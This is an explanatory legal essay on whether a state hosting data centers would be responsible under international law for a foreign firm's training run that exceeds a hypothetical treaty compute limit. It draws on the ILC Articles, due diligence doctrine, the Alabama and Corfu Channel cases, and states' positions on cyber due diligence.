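# Would a state hosting data centers be responsible for prohibited AI training directed from abroad?

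## The question and the legal terms it needs

State responsibility is the branch of international law that determines when a state has broken its obligations and what it owes to others as a result. A state is not normally responsible for what a private company does on its territory, but it may be responsible for what its own officials did, or failed to do, about the company. Courts and arbitrators have developed the law on such failures since the nineteenth century, in disputes over warships, embassies, smelter fumes and naval mines. The same law would apply if states agreed to limit the training of artificial intelligence and a firm then broke the limit in data centers it rented in another state.

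Training an AI model means running a very large calculation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Engineers call the number of arithmetic operations in that calculation its compute. Compute is a convenient quantity for a treaty to cap because it is a rough guide to how capable the finished model will be, and anyone who knows how many chips ran, how fast and for how long can estimate it. No binding international limit on compute exists as of December 2026, so any answer about a host state's responsibility applies existing law to an agreement that states have not yet made.

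### A worked case

Suppose that an agreement forbids any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. A firm managed from state D (the directing state) rents 50,000 AI chips for 90 days in data centers in state H (the host state). Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that they reach 40% of that speed. The total is then

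50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is over the limit by more than half. The cluster gets through 2 × 10¹⁹ operations each second, so it crosses the line after five million seconds, late on day 58. Until then the run is smaller than the agreement allows, whatever the firm intends. The firm's engineers need never set foot in H. They can send in their code and data over a network and take the finished model out the same way.

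Much of the case against H depends on which states have joined the agreement. If D and H are both parties, the dispute is about what H promised, because a state can agree not to carry out large training runs itself without agreeing to police everyone on its territory. If only D is a party, the agreement puts no duties on H, since a treaty binds only the states that accept it. D may have broken its promise to the other parties, and H's data centers made the run possible, but holding H responsible requires a duty from outside the agreement. If neither state is a party, the run exceeds a limit that only other states have accepted, and a complaint against H would have to rest entirely on general international law.

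### The firm's act and the host's failure to act

The usual starting point is the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which lawyers call the Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission is a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly to codify and develop international law. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law, the unwritten law formed by what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it.

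Under article 1, a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits. Article 2 defines such an act as an action or omission that is attributable to the state and breaches an international obligation binding on the state at the time. Conduct is attributable to a state when the law treats it as the state's own.

The training run itself is not attributable to H. The International Law Commission (2007) explained in its commentary that the conduct of private persons is not as such the conduct of the state, with limited exceptions, such as when a firm acts on the state's instructions. The Commission also warned that attribution requires more than a causal link, so even if the run could not have happened without H's territory, electricity and chips, that would not make it an act of H.

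What H's own regulators, police and licensing offices fail to do counts as H's conduct just as much as what they do. The International Law Commission found claims over omissions at least as numerous as claims over positive acts, and saw no difference in principle between the two. It cited a case from 1923, when gunmen on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking out the border between Greece and Albania. Jurists advising the League of Nations replied that a state is responsible for such a political crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent the crime and to pursue, arrest and try the criminal. The International Law Commission also gave the example of a foreign embassy seized by private individuals. The host state is not responsible for the seizure itself, but it is responsible if it fails to take all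 necessary steps to protect the embassy or to regain control of it. The International Court of Justice had decided the Tehran hostages case against Iran partly on that basis, because the authorities failed to act when the situation plainly called for it.

A complaint against H would follow the same pattern. It would allege that H had a duty to stop the training run or report it, and did neither. Nobody would need to show that H trained the model. Under article 3, a state cannot escape responsibility by pleading that it complied with its internal law, even where that law obliged it to act as it did, so H could not excuse itself by citing a trade-secrets statute that kept inspectors out of the data center.

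The answer therefore depends on the second element of article 2, breach of an international obligation. H's failure to act during those 90 days is a breach only if some rule required H to act.

### Primary and secondary rules

The Articles do not supply that rule. The International Law Commission limited them to what it called secondary rules, which determine when a state is responsible for breaking an obligation and what follows from the breach. Primary rules, found in treaties, custom and elsewhere, set the obligations themselves. A ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations would be a primary rule, as would a duty on host states to prevent such runs.

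The division determines where to look for answers to the two questions that matter most to H. One is whether a state can be responsible when nobody has suffered damage. The Commission's position was that damage is not a general requirement, and that whether it is needed depends on the primary rule. It gave the example of a treaty that obliges its parties to enact a uniform law. A state that fails to enact the law is in breach, and no other party has to show a loss. By the same reasoning, if the AI agreement obliged H to license large data centers by a certain date and H missed the deadline, H would be in breach even if no firm ever rented a chip there.

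The other question is how much H must have known. Here too the Commission declined to lay down a general rule, or even a presumption. Some obligations depend on what state officials knew or intended, some on negligence, and some on neither. The Articles alone therefore do not determine whether H is responsible for a training run that its officials never noticed. The answer depends on which primary rule applies and what knowledge that rule requires.

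### Conduct, result and due diligence

Primary rules can impose obligations of result or of conduct. An obligation of result requires a state to secure an outcome, and the state breaches it if that outcome does not occur, however hard it tried. An obligation of conduct requires a state to make proper efforts, and a state that does so has complied even if the bad outcome occurs. The International Law Commission thought this distinction helped in working out when a breach has happened, but attached no special consequences to it.

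In the variant where both states are parties, suppose H had a sound licensing law and competent inspectors, but the firm split its order among five shell companies, each renting 10,000 chips, and forged the paperwork. H broke its obligation on day 58 if it had guaranteed that no run above the limit would take place on its territory. If it had undertaken to take appropriate measures against such runs, it has a good case that it complied. Real treaty language is often less clear than either formula, and which wording creates which kind of obligation is still disputed.

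Under article 14 of the Articles, a state breaches an obligation to prevent a given event when the event occurs, and the breach lasts for as long as the event continues. If the event is a run above the limit, H's breach could begin on day 58 at the earliest and would end when the chips stopped. If a hardware fault had ended the run on day 40, at about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, H would not have breached a duty to prevent runs above the limit, even if its officials had paid no attention. H could still have breached a separate duty to inspect or report, which is one reason the precise content of a host state's duty matters.

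Due diligence is the care that a state must take to keep others from causing a harm or a breach, judged by what is reasonable in its circumstances. The 1871 Treaty of Washington expressly named it for an arbitration between the United States and Britain over Confederate warships that had come from British shipyards, a reasonable parallel for a foreign customer using a host country's industry. Penelope Ridings, who leads the International Law Commission's current work on the subject, covered this history in a talk to European government lawyers, *Due Diligence in International Law* (2025). She described the modern standard in phrases taken from the case law: a state must "deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost". Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, so a state that does its utmost and still fails has not breached it.

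The most recent authority is the International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. As Ridings summarized it, what due diligence requires varies with the state's circumstances and capabilities and can change over time, but the assessment is objective, so the state's own view of its efforts is not decisive. The state must both adopt suitable rules and show some vigilance in enforcing them. Besson's Hague Academy lectures, *Due Diligence in International Law* (2023), identified six factors that make the standard stricter or looser: the state's knowledge of the risk, its capacity to act, its control over the source, the likelihood of harm, the severity of that harm, and any special vulnerability of those the duty protects. On that approach, a rich state with a large data center industry and a specialist regulator owes more than a small state with a single rented site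 and no government engineers.

How far the climate opinion applies to data centers is uncertain. The Court set the standard it called "stringent" for environmental harm. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, a contribution to the Commission's debate, Commission member Oyarzábal (2026) cautioned against using environmental law as a template for other fields, because some of its elements may be too closely tied to environmental matters.

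H's legal position can also depend on what due diligence is, which is disputed. It may be only a standard for measuring how well a state has performed some other duty. In that case, the charge that H was careless is incomplete until somebody identifies the duty that H performed carelessly. Or it may be a duty in its own right, which would bind H whatever it had or had not signed. Ridings found support for both readings in what states have said and done. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, adds a third reading, that due diligence is a general principle of international law. The International Law Commission took up the topic in 2025 and discussed a first report in 2026. Its page on the topic, *Due diligence in international law* (2026), lists the outcome as work in progress.

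### Two general rules

If no agreement binds H, a complaint would have to rely on one of two customary rules. Under the Corfu Channel rule, which the International Court of Justice stated in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Under the no-harm rule, which goes back to the Trail Smelter arbitration, a state must take care to prevent significant harm to other states from activities under its jurisdiction or control.

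People often treat the Corfu Channel rule and the no-harm rule as one. In many disputes this makes no difference, since an activity that damages a neighbor usually infringes the neighbor's rights as well. With AI training, however, one rule can apply without the other. Under the Corfu Channel rule, a complaining state would have to name a right that the run infringed and show that H knew of the run or must have known. The rule as the Court worded it contains no threshold of damage. Under the no-harm rule, the complaining state would have to show that the training creates a risk of significant harm across borders. This rule can apply even if the activity is lawful, and regardless of who has signed which treaty.

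Suppose that only D is a party, and that the finished model sits on the firm's servers and harms nobody. A complaint under the no-harm rule looks weak, unless the risk the model posed is enough by itself. A complaint under the Corfu Channel rule looks stronger, because the other parties have a right that D keep its promise. But the firm never made that promise, and it is far from obvious that a private training run in H is an act contrary to anybody's rights. Ridings listed the general question of which rights can trigger the duty among the matters that the recent court opinions left unresolved. If neither D nor H is a party, the complaining state could not rely on a right to have the compute limit respected, and would need some other right or evidence of danger.

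Ridings observed that states in the climate proceedings used "prevention principle", "no-harm principle" and "duty of due diligence" in overlapping and inconsistent ways. Oyarzábal suggested keeping "no-harm rule" for the broad foundation and "prevention principle" for its environmental version, which has a threshold of significant harm, with due diligence as the standard for judging compliance. This usage would be tidier, but it is a proposal, and most existing material uses "no-harm rule" for a duty that includes the threshold.

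### Four views of the host's duty

There are four main views on where H's duty could come from. The first is that the Corfu Channel and no-harm rules are general enough to bind host states already, with or without an AI agreement. The second is that such general principles do not cover a training run, and that H is free to do nothing until a specific rule requires it to act. The third is that this is true for ordinary computing, but a risk of catastrophe creates a duty to act no matter what H has signed. The fourth is that states should not leave the matter to general law, and that they have to write a workable duty into the AI agreement, with terms on who checks, who reports and how soon.

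Their disagreements are about whether a training run counts as harm to other states, how much H must know, what it can see and control inside a data center, which measures it must take, and how H, D and any other state involved should share responsibility.

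## The view that a general duty already binds host states

On this view, H can be responsible for the training run whether or not it has joined an AI agreement, because every state already has a customary duty to take care that others do not use its territory to injure foreign states. The duty applies to a data center as it does to a shipyard, since both stand on the state's territory. Supporters can cite two old arbitrations and a more recent debate about hacking in which many governments have accepted such a duty as law.

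### Warships from private British yards

During the American Civil War the Confederacy obtained warships from private yards in Britain, which had proclaimed its neutrality in May 1861. A Liverpool yard built one of them as "number 290". American diplomats warned the British government about the ship during its construction, but the government ordered its detention too late for anyone to carry out the order. The ship sailed to the Azores, where two other vessels sent from Britain equipped and armed it, and it went to war as the *Alabama*. By one account it captured and destroyed seventy American vessels.

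In the 1871 Treaty of Washington, the United States and Britain agreed to send the resulting claims to five arbitrators, who would apply three rules, reproduced in *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims* (1872). A neutral government had to use due diligence to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from fitting out, arming or equipping a vessel that it had "reasonable ground to believe" was meant for war against a power with which it was at peace. It had to use the same diligence to stop such a vessel from leaving if it had been specially adapted for war, "in whole or in part", within the jurisdiction. It also had to keep either side from using its ports as a naval base. The duty of diligence covered private shipbuilders because it extended to all persons within the jurisdiction. Britain's own lawyers, in the *Argument of Her Britannic Majesty's Counsel* (London Gazette, October 1872), gave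 the *Alabama* as an example of a ship with "special adaptation for warlike use".

All five arbitrators, including Britain's Sir Alexander Cockburn, found that Britain had failed in its duty over the *Alabama*. Four found the same for the *Florida*, another Liverpool ship. The tribunal voted four to one to award the United States $15.5 million in gold, and Cockburn refused to sign.

The tribunal held that a neutral had to exercise diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that a lapse would create for either side in the war. Britain could not plead that its law gave it too few powers to act. A court at Nassau, in the Bahamas, had acquitted the *Florida*, but the acquittal did not relieve Britain of its responsibility under international law. The tribunal also faulted Britain's conduct after the *Alabama* escaped. The pursuit was so poor that it led nowhere, and on several occasions colonial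 ports freely admitted the ship when they should have proceeded against it.

The training case is closely similar, since a foreign customer orders a dangerous capability from private industry in a country that is not itself hostile, and takes the product away. Another government might write to H on day 20, naming the firm and giving the data center's address. H's ministries might pass the letter around for weeks and issue a stop order on day 89 that reaches the right office only after the run has finished and the firm has copied the model abroad. H would then have done roughly what Britain did. Having the final adjustments made in another country would not help H much, since the *Alabama* took on its guns in the Azores. If H afterwards rented the same firm more chips to run the finished model, it would resemble the colonial ports.

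However, the tribunal did not hold Britain responsible for every ship that sailed from its ports. It cleared Britain over six of the cruisers and excluded five other vessels from consideration for lack of evidence. The *Shenandoah* had left London as a merchant ship, the *Sea King*, and became a warship near Madeira. The arbitrators unanimously found no lack of diligence by Britain up to then. They held Britain responsible for that ship, by three votes to two, only because it later secretly took on more men at Melbourne. If the firm's order looks like any other large commercial order, H is in the same position as Britain was when the *Sea King* left London.

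The award is limited as authority for a general duty because the arbitrators applied three rules that the two governments had written for the arbitration. According to the British case in the London Gazette, Britain agreed to let the tribunal judge it by these rules but declined to accept them as the international law in force when the claims arose. The award is therefore better evidence of what diligence requires once a duty exists than of a duty that binds every state.

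The facts also differ on an important point, the purpose of the activity. The forbidden ships were meant for war against a particular state, a purpose specified in the rules, and that state was already fighting for its survival. A firm that trains a very large model may only want to sell it. H could have excellent grounds to believe that the run will exceed 10²⁶ operations but none to believe that anyone intends to use the model against another country.

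### The duty that comes with territory

The Island of Palmas arbitration gives a reason for the duty that does not depend on war or neutrality. The United States and the Netherlands both claimed a small island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. In the *Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 1928), the sole arbitrator, Max Huber of Switzerland, had to decide what gives a state title to territory. Huber reasoned that sovereignty is the exclusive right to act as a state within an area, and that this right carries a duty to protect the rights of other states there. Those rights include their integrity and inviolability in peace and war, and whatever they may claim for their nationals abroad. He argued that sovereignty must involve more than keeping other states out, because it divides up the space in which people act so that they have at least a minimum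 of protection everywhere.

This reasoning suits data centers because no other state may send inspectors into H's buildings without H's consent. D can regulate the firm at its headquarters, but D's officials cannot enter the data center to count the chips. If H has no duty to inspect, it may decline to, and other states have no lawful way to make up for the missing inspection.

Huber used the duty to explain why a claim to territory needs some actual administration behind it, in a case where neither government had accused the other of failing to protect anybody. The duty also covers only "the rights of other States", so a complaining state would still have to show that it had a right for H to protect.

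### Default rules and new technology

The Corfu Channel rule came out of a dispute over naval mines, and the no-harm rule is usually traced to one over smelter fumes. Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *Cyber Due Diligence*, argued that neither rule is limited to the kind of case it came from. In their view, general international law applies by default to every type of state activity unless an exception or a more specific rule displaces it, so anyone who wants to exempt a technology has to identify such an exception or rule. Much of the earlier debate had been about whether states had agreed on a special due diligence rule for cyberspace, which they therefore thought was the wrong question. They wrote about information and communication technologies, but added that the protective duties cover other technologies too.

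Coco and de Souza Dias distinguished the two rules. Their example for the Corfu Channel rule was a series of cyberattacks on medical research organizations during the COVID-19 pandemic, which they considered contrary to the targeted states' rights regardless of any material harm. An act that takes place entirely inside the host state can be enough, which helps the view, because the training run takes place entirely inside H. But the act must contravene another state's rights, and some acts, including some espionage, affect a state without doing so.

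Coco and de Souza Dias followed the International Law Commission in counting a low probability of disaster as a risk of significant harm under the no-harm rule. They also rejected the idea that the rule protects only the environment or covers only physical injury.

They also split the Corfu Channel duty into two parts. First, a state must have a minimum of government machinery. They thought this was probably an obligation of result, because otherwise a state could escape the whole duty by never equipping itself to perform it. Second, the state must use that machinery diligently, which is an obligation of conduct that grows with the state's capacity. If H had no official responsible for reading a warning about a data center, it would fail the first part.

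Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, reached a similar position through a single "harm prevention rule", which protects other states' interests broadly and makes a state accountable because of its proximity to the risk, through territory, jurisdiction or control. Kreuzer described it as a general customary rule. Lawyers normally establish custom inductively, by collecting what states do and say in a field, but in a new field there may be little to collect. Kreuzer therefore supplemented induction with deduction from the general rule, then looked at how far states had endorsed the result for cyberspace. Only someone who accepts this method, rather than insisting on practice in each field, can apply the rule to AI training before states have built up any practice on it.

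The two accounts disagree about when a host state is in breach. Coco and de Souza Dias hold that a state breaches the Corfu Channel rule only when the act contrary to another state's rights occurs, and breaches the no-harm rule only if harm follows and the state then fails to compensate the victim. Kreuzer held that harm is not an element of the wrongful act. Suppose H ignores every warning, the training run finishes, and the model turns out to be harmless. Under the no-harm rule as Coco and de Souza Dias describe it, H is not in breach because there is no harm to compensate. On Kreuzer's account, H's negligence toward a risk of significant harm could itself be a breach. Kreuzer's account is more useful to anyone who wants to stop dangerous training before it causes damage, and it fits the International Law Commission's position that damage is not a general requirement of responsibility.

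The default argument rebuts the objection that computing is too new for the old rules to cover, but it does not show that a training run falls within those rules. Coco and de Souza Dias themselves said that general rules apply to an activity only so far as it falls within their scope. Kreuzer's concept of cyber harm, for example, centers on the exploitation of vulnerabilities in code and leaves out human error, social engineering and harmful content. A training run on rented chips does not break into anything, so only the general rule could cover it, and the practice on hacking would not support that application.

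### States that call the duty binding in cyberspace

That practice is still the best available evidence that governments accept such a duty for computers at all. *Due diligence*, a collection of national positions published by the NATO-affiliated cyber defense center CCDCOE, lists twelve states that endorse a binding duty: Australia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The African Union, Austria, Costa Rica and Denmark have also described it as an obligation. A smaller group, including Israel and the United Kingdom, treats it as a voluntary norm.

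The positions differ on what sets off the duty and on whether the harm has to be physical:

| State or body | What triggers the duty | Non-physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| African Union (2024) | An internationally wrongful act that the state knows or should know of | No separate statement |
| Austria (2024) | Cyber activity contrary to another state's rights | Included by example: a criminal group encrypts a foreign ministry's files for ransom |
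| Costa Rica (2023) | An act contrary to another state's rights, or significant transboundary harm | Expressly included, even where no state's rights are infringed |
| Czech Republic (2024) | Serious adverse consequences for the target state | Expressly included, for example interference with critical infrastructure |
| Denmark (2023) | Potentially significant harm to legally protected interests | No separate statement; inconvenience and minor disruption are not enough |

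Costa Rica's position supports the view most strongly. It accepts both general duties and extends the no-harm rule to non-physical harm, giving online incitement to violence and disinformation campaigns as examples. A state that takes this position can hardly object that a computer model is not physical. The interests protected in Denmark's position include those of "the international community as a whole", and that phrase could be more useful for AI than Denmark may have intended. Finland took a technology-neutral position when it told a UN working group, as Coco and de Souza Dias quoted it, that the duty covers activities causing serious harm to other states "whether using ICTs or otherwise".

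Other formulations of the duty are less useful. The African Union and Australia both refer to internationally wrongful acts, which only states and international organizations can commit, so a private firm's training run would not count. China's 2021 statement is much broader, providing that no state shall knowingly allow its territory to be used for ICT activities that "undermine national security or interests". That would cover training almost any foreign model that worried the Chinese government, and few governments are likely to accept so broad a duty.

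All of these statements are about harmful cyber operations. In the typical case, an attacker stops a victim's files or hospitals from working. A government can accept a duty to act against a ransomware gang without accepting a duty to act against a company that is training an AI model. The statements support the view that the general rules apply to computers, but extending those rules to training is an argument by analogy.

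Some authors, including Coco and Dias, have written about due diligence and AI. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* covers a state's possible responsibility for failing to ensure, during development, that an AI system complies with international law. It also covers possible responsibility in connection with the conduct of other states or private actors. This supports the idea that legal duties can attach to AI before anyone uses it. But the article deals with military systems, and a state that develops or buys a weapon is in a very different position from one with a rented data center on its territory.

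### The three variants

The view is strongest where both D and H are parties to the agreement. The Tallinn Manual, a 2017 study of the law on cyber operations, suggests a test for private conduct, which Coco and de Souza Dias discuss. The test is whether the act would have been unlawful if the host state had done it itself. If H's own government had trained a model with 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, it would have broken its promise to the other parties. On this test, the firm's run is the kind of act that H must not knowingly allow, even if the agreement has no clause on private firms.

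The general duty can thus fill a gap in a badly drafted treaty, but it is less helpful if the treaty has its own detailed inspection scheme. H could then argue that the parties had settled exactly what hosts owed one another, and that the scheme displaced the general duty. The other parties would answer that a scheme for routine inspections does not cover a host that knows of a prohibited training run and does nothing to stop it. Their answer seems better, unless the text shows that the parties meant the scheme to be exhaustive.

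If only D is a party to the agreement, much depends on whether D's government was behind the run. If it instructed the firm to train the model abroad to get around the limit, the firm's conduct may be attributable to D, and D would then have broken its promise on H's territory. The African Union takes the position that a state must not permit another state to use ICTs on its territory to commit internationally wrongful acts against a third state, which covers this situation almost exactly. H would not have to be a party to the agreement, because the wrongful act is D's. If H knew, this is the strongest case for holding a host that never signed responsible.

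The case is much weaker if the firm acted on its own. D may have broken a promise to supervise its companies, but that failure occurred within D's government and did not involve the use of H's territory. Only the private firm's computing took place in H. The Tallinn test does not support the case either, because H never accepted the limit and could lawfully have done the same training run itself.

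### Which right does the run violate?

Supporters reply that the Corfu Channel judgment refers to acts contrary to the rights of *other* states, and that this wording does not depend on what the host has promised. Coco and de Souza Dias criticized the Tallinn test on similar grounds. They pointed out that the Manual does not settle whether the test concerns the host's own obligations in the abstract or the actual circumstances, and that an act by a private group can be contrary to a state's rights even if the same act by the host would have been lawful. Their example is an armed group that attacks a foreign state's soldiers during a cross-border conflict. On the supporters' view, the other parties to the AI agreement have a right that D respect the limit, and H must not knowingly let its territory be used to defeat that right.

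However, the precedents all involve rights that the state owing the duty had to respect itself. The United States could demand neutrality from Britain. In the Corfu Channel case, Albania had to respect Britain's right of passage through the strait. The integrity and inviolability that Huber mentioned are rights that a state holds against every other state. A right to see the compute limit respected comes from a treaty, and the parties hold it only against one another. If custom obliged H to protect that right, the Corfu Channel rule would give the parties much of what H had declined to give them when it chose not to sign. A court could perhaps distinguish between obeying the limit and taking care not to help others break it, but it would have to extend the rule to do so and apply it against a state that had stayed out of the treaty.

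Where neither D nor H is a party, even the treaty right is missing, and the complaining state has to look for another:

- Territorial sovereignty protects a state against intrusions, and a training run in H does nothing on anyone else's soil.
- The rule against intervention protects matters that each state may decide for itself, such as its elections. Coco and de Souza Dias thought that interference with such functions could breach the Corfu Channel rule even if it happened wholly within the host state. But training a model does not interfere with an election. Someone would have to use the model for that.
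- If the firm trained on files stolen from a foreign ministry, the theft may well be contrary to that state's rights. H's duty would then concern the theft, and would be the same for a run of 10²⁰ operations.
- A compute limit could in time become customary law that binds states outside the agreement, or protect an interest of the international community as a whole, in the Danish phrase. For now this is only a possibility.

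None of these gives the complaining state a right against training above a certain size. That state would have to rely instead on the no-harm rule and show that the training run created a risk of significant harm.

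## The view that no duty exists without a specific rule

Lawyers who take the second view think a state may decide what to police on its own territory until it accepts a rule to the contrary, and no state has accepted one on AI training. They think this is why it is hard to name a right that the training run infringes. They see due diligence as a standard for how carefully a state must carry out an obligation it already has, which cannot create a new obligation.

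This view's premise goes back at least to the *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. The *Lotus* approach puts the burden on whoever accuses H to identify a specific rule, whereas Coco and de Souza Dias would require anyone who wants to exempt a new technology to identify an exception.

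### McDonald's argument

McDonald (2019), an assistant legal adviser at the British Foreign Office writing in a personal capacity, argued for this view in detail. He first distinguished two senses of "due diligence". A company "does due diligence" before a merger to avoid a bad bargain, and a ministry may do much the same before a risky project to avoid wasted money or a scandal. In the legal sense, "acting with due diligence" means taking the care that a rule demands, so as not to break it. McDonald thought that in both senses the state is essentially finding out the facts before it acts.

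Due diligence in the legal sense therefore depends on a specific rule. Some rules expressly require care, and others require it as an element or by necessary implication, but a lawyer can tell whether a rule does so only by reading it. McDonald complained that academic writers had called due diligence a principle, a norm, a rule and an obligation without explaining its basis.

He then reviewed the judgments of the International Court of Justice that academics cite for a general duty, and argued that the Court had started from a particular rule each time. In the *Pulp Mills* case, Argentina accused Uruguay of breaking a 1975 treaty that obliged both states to protect the water of the river between them and prevent its pollution. Uruguay would have been responsible if it had failed to diligently enforce its regulations on a public or private operator, but the Court found no conclusive evidence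 of such a failure. The Court used diligence as the standard for judging how well Uruguay had performed its treaty obligation.

In the *Armed Activities* case, the Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Uganda of breaching an "obligation of vigilance" in territory that Ugandan troops occupied. The Congo also listed specific provisions from seven treaty regimes, and much of its claim depended on whether Uganda's forces had replaced the Congolese government's authority with their own. McDonald concluded that "vigilance", though it sounds like a general duty, summarized those specific obligations and was not a further rule.

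He relied most on the *Bosnian Genocide* case, in which Bosnia accused Serbia of failing to prevent the Srebrenica massacre of 1995. The Court said that the duty to prevent varies from treaty to treaty, depending on the wording and the acts to be prevented. It expressly declined to state the law for every obligation to prevent. On McDonald's reading, a court could not require H to take the same steps in a data center that states must take under the genocide treaty or a river treaty.

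This seems right, but McDonald also inferred from the passage that no general duty exists, which the Court did not say. A general duty could exist with content different from that of the treaties. His description of diligence as fact-finding is also too narrow for *Pulp Mills*, where the Court asked about enforcement against operators. If H knew exactly who was renting the 50,000 chips and did nothing, its diligence would be poor despite its excellent fact-finding.

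McDonald also made a practical argument. Governments often take more care than the law requires, and they can do so comfortably because they do not have to say where the law stops. McDonald feared that they would become more reluctant to adopt such safeguards if lawyers treated them as evidence of a general legal duty. In 2013, for example, the United States adopted a policy for strikes on terrorist targets outside areas of active hostilities that required "near certainty" that no non-combatants would die, although the law of war permits more risk. Since 2011, British guidance has required officials to assess the human rights risks before helping foreign police forces and armies. A Sudanese lawyer who went to court in 2015 over British training for Sudan's army accepted that this guidance neither required nor prohibited any particular decision.

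H might introduce know-your-customer checks, which make compute providers identify their customers, to protect its reputation or keep its supply of foreign chips. McDonald's reasoning implies that H would not accept a duty toward other states by doing so. That is sound, since a practice becomes custom only if states follow it from a sense of legal obligation. The chilling effect is more speculative, and McDonald gave no example of a government that had dropped a safeguard for this reason. He also accepted that such practice could become custom if it spread widely enough and states came to regard it as law.

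### How much *Corfu Channel* decided

The hardest case for this view is *Corfu Channel*. British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and the Court found that Albania knew of the minefield or must have known. Albania should therefore have notified shipping in general and warned the approaching ships. The Court derived these obligations from basic considerations of humanity, free communication at sea, and what lawyers now call the Corfu Channel rule. McDonald concluded that the duty to take care came from these principles and not from a separate duty of diligence.

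One can read the case even more narrowly. Albania failed to warn ships that were exercising a right of passage, though a warning would have been easy to give and would have saved lives. A training run doesn't endanger sailors or block shipping, so two of the three principles do not obviously apply to it. On the remaining principle, McDonald quoted the international lawyer Sarah Heathcote, who argued that states owe each other diligence only over established rights, such as innocent passage, and not over mere interests. Her example was a state that fails to prevent the collapse of its banking system and so sets off a global financial crisis. Other states would suffer badly, but she thought that any claim would probably have to rest on an abuse of rights.

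For a state outside the AI agreement, the training run looks more like the banking collapse than the minefield. Other governments have a strong interest in what happens in H's data centers, but it is hard to identify an existing right that H has failed to protect.

McDonald makes a good argument against a free-standing principle of diligence, but it leaves the Corfu Channel rule in place. That rule is one of the three principles from which he derived Albania's duty, and the Court attributed it to "every State". If it is a primary rule, H can owe diligence under it without any AI agreement. To show that H owes nothing, one would have to add Heathcote's point and argue that the run infringes no established right.

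### Governments that deny a binding duty in cyberspace

Four governments have expressed doubts in their own statements on cyberspace, and their doubts are not identical.

In its December 2020 position paper, New Zealand said it was not yet convinced that a due diligence obligation specific to cyberspace had formed. It added that any such obligation should require only reasonable steps within a state's capacity, and that states need not monitor all cyber activity on their territory.

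Roy Schöndorf, Israel's deputy attorney general for international law, set out the country's position in a speech the same month. He warned against carrying rules over from other fields to cyberspace. He pointed out that national computer emergency teams already exchange information and help one another voluntarily. Israel had not seen widespread practice beyond this, or the sense of legal obligation that a customary rule would require.

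In June 2021, the United Kingdom noted that states had called the duty a non-binding norm. It took this as a sign that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule for cyberspace, but it still thought it important that states take practicable steps against harmful activity.

The United States went furthest toward this view. In its 2021 contribution to a UN collection of national positions, it said it had not identified the state practice and sense of legal obligation needed to show that due diligence is a general obligation under international law.

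The British and New Zealand statements deny that there is a rule made for cyberspace, but they are compatible with Coco and de Souza Dias's argument that older general rules apply there. Only the American statement directly rejects the general obligation on which a claim against H would rely. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice held that new custom requires extensive and virtually uniform practice, including that of the states whose interests are specially affected. The United States hosts more AI computing power than any other country, so a customary duty on hosts would be difficult to establish over its objection.

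This argument works only against a new rule. If the Corfu Channel rule has bound every state since at least 1949, a government cannot exempt itself from it by objecting in 2021, and the dispute is again about what the rule covers.

### The status of the UN norm

The norm Britain referred to comes from a 2015 report to the UN General Assembly by a group of experts from twenty governments. The experts agreed on eleven norms for state behavior in cyberspace, including one that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed with information technology. They described all eleven as voluntary and non-binding. The General Assembly later called on states to be guided by the report, but this did not turn the norms into law.

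In a single sentence in the part of the report on international law, the experts also wrote that states *must* not use proxies to commit wrongful acts, but *should* seek to ensure that non-state actors do not use their territory for such acts. Given this careful choice of verbs, it is hard to believe that the experts thought they were recording a settled obligation about territory.

The British inference from this is still too strong, because a voluntary norm can exist alongside a binding rule on the same subject. UN member states agreed in 2021 that the norms do not replace or alter their legal obligations. The norm's status shows that the governments had not agreed on a binding duty in 2015, but one could still have existed.

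Governments have not agreed on such a rule in later UN negotiations either. According to Digital Watch's summary of a session near the end of one five-year process, the European Union, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed that the draft did not adequately reflect the discussions of due diligence.

### The International Law Commission's unfinished work

The International Law Commission could narrow the disagreement, but it took up the topic of due diligence only in 2025, and its project is at an early stage. The proposal for the topic, *La diligence due en droit international* (Ridings, 2024), began from the idea that states must prevent the use of their territory for activities that injure other states' rights and interests or cause them damage.

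Ridings's first report, UN document A/CN.4/792, is dated 4 March 2026. According to *International Law Commission*, a page on her website, the report reviewed material from the late nineteenth century onward, traced how the understanding of due diligence had changed, and identified questions for later reports. It did not decide whether due diligence is an obligation in its own right. In the debate on 6 July, Oyarzábal agreed with her that a categorical position would be premature.

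According to the International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026), Ridings introduced the report on 29 June, the members debated it at five meetings between 30 June and 6 July, and she summed up on 7 July. On 28 July the Commission adopted the chapter on due diligence for its annual report. It sent draft articles on other topics, such as piracy, to its drafting committee that summer, but it had no draft text on due diligence to send. A lawyer arguing for or against H can therefore cite the members' opinions but no rule proposed by the Commission.

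Governments could comment in the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee. According to its *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026), the committee held four meetings from 26 to 28 October on the Commission's last two annual reports, which also cover many other topics. States have also been asked for examples of their practice, which Ridings will use in her second report. Examples from computing, if governments submit any, could matter more to H than another survey of old arbitrations.

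### A standalone duty or a standard of conduct

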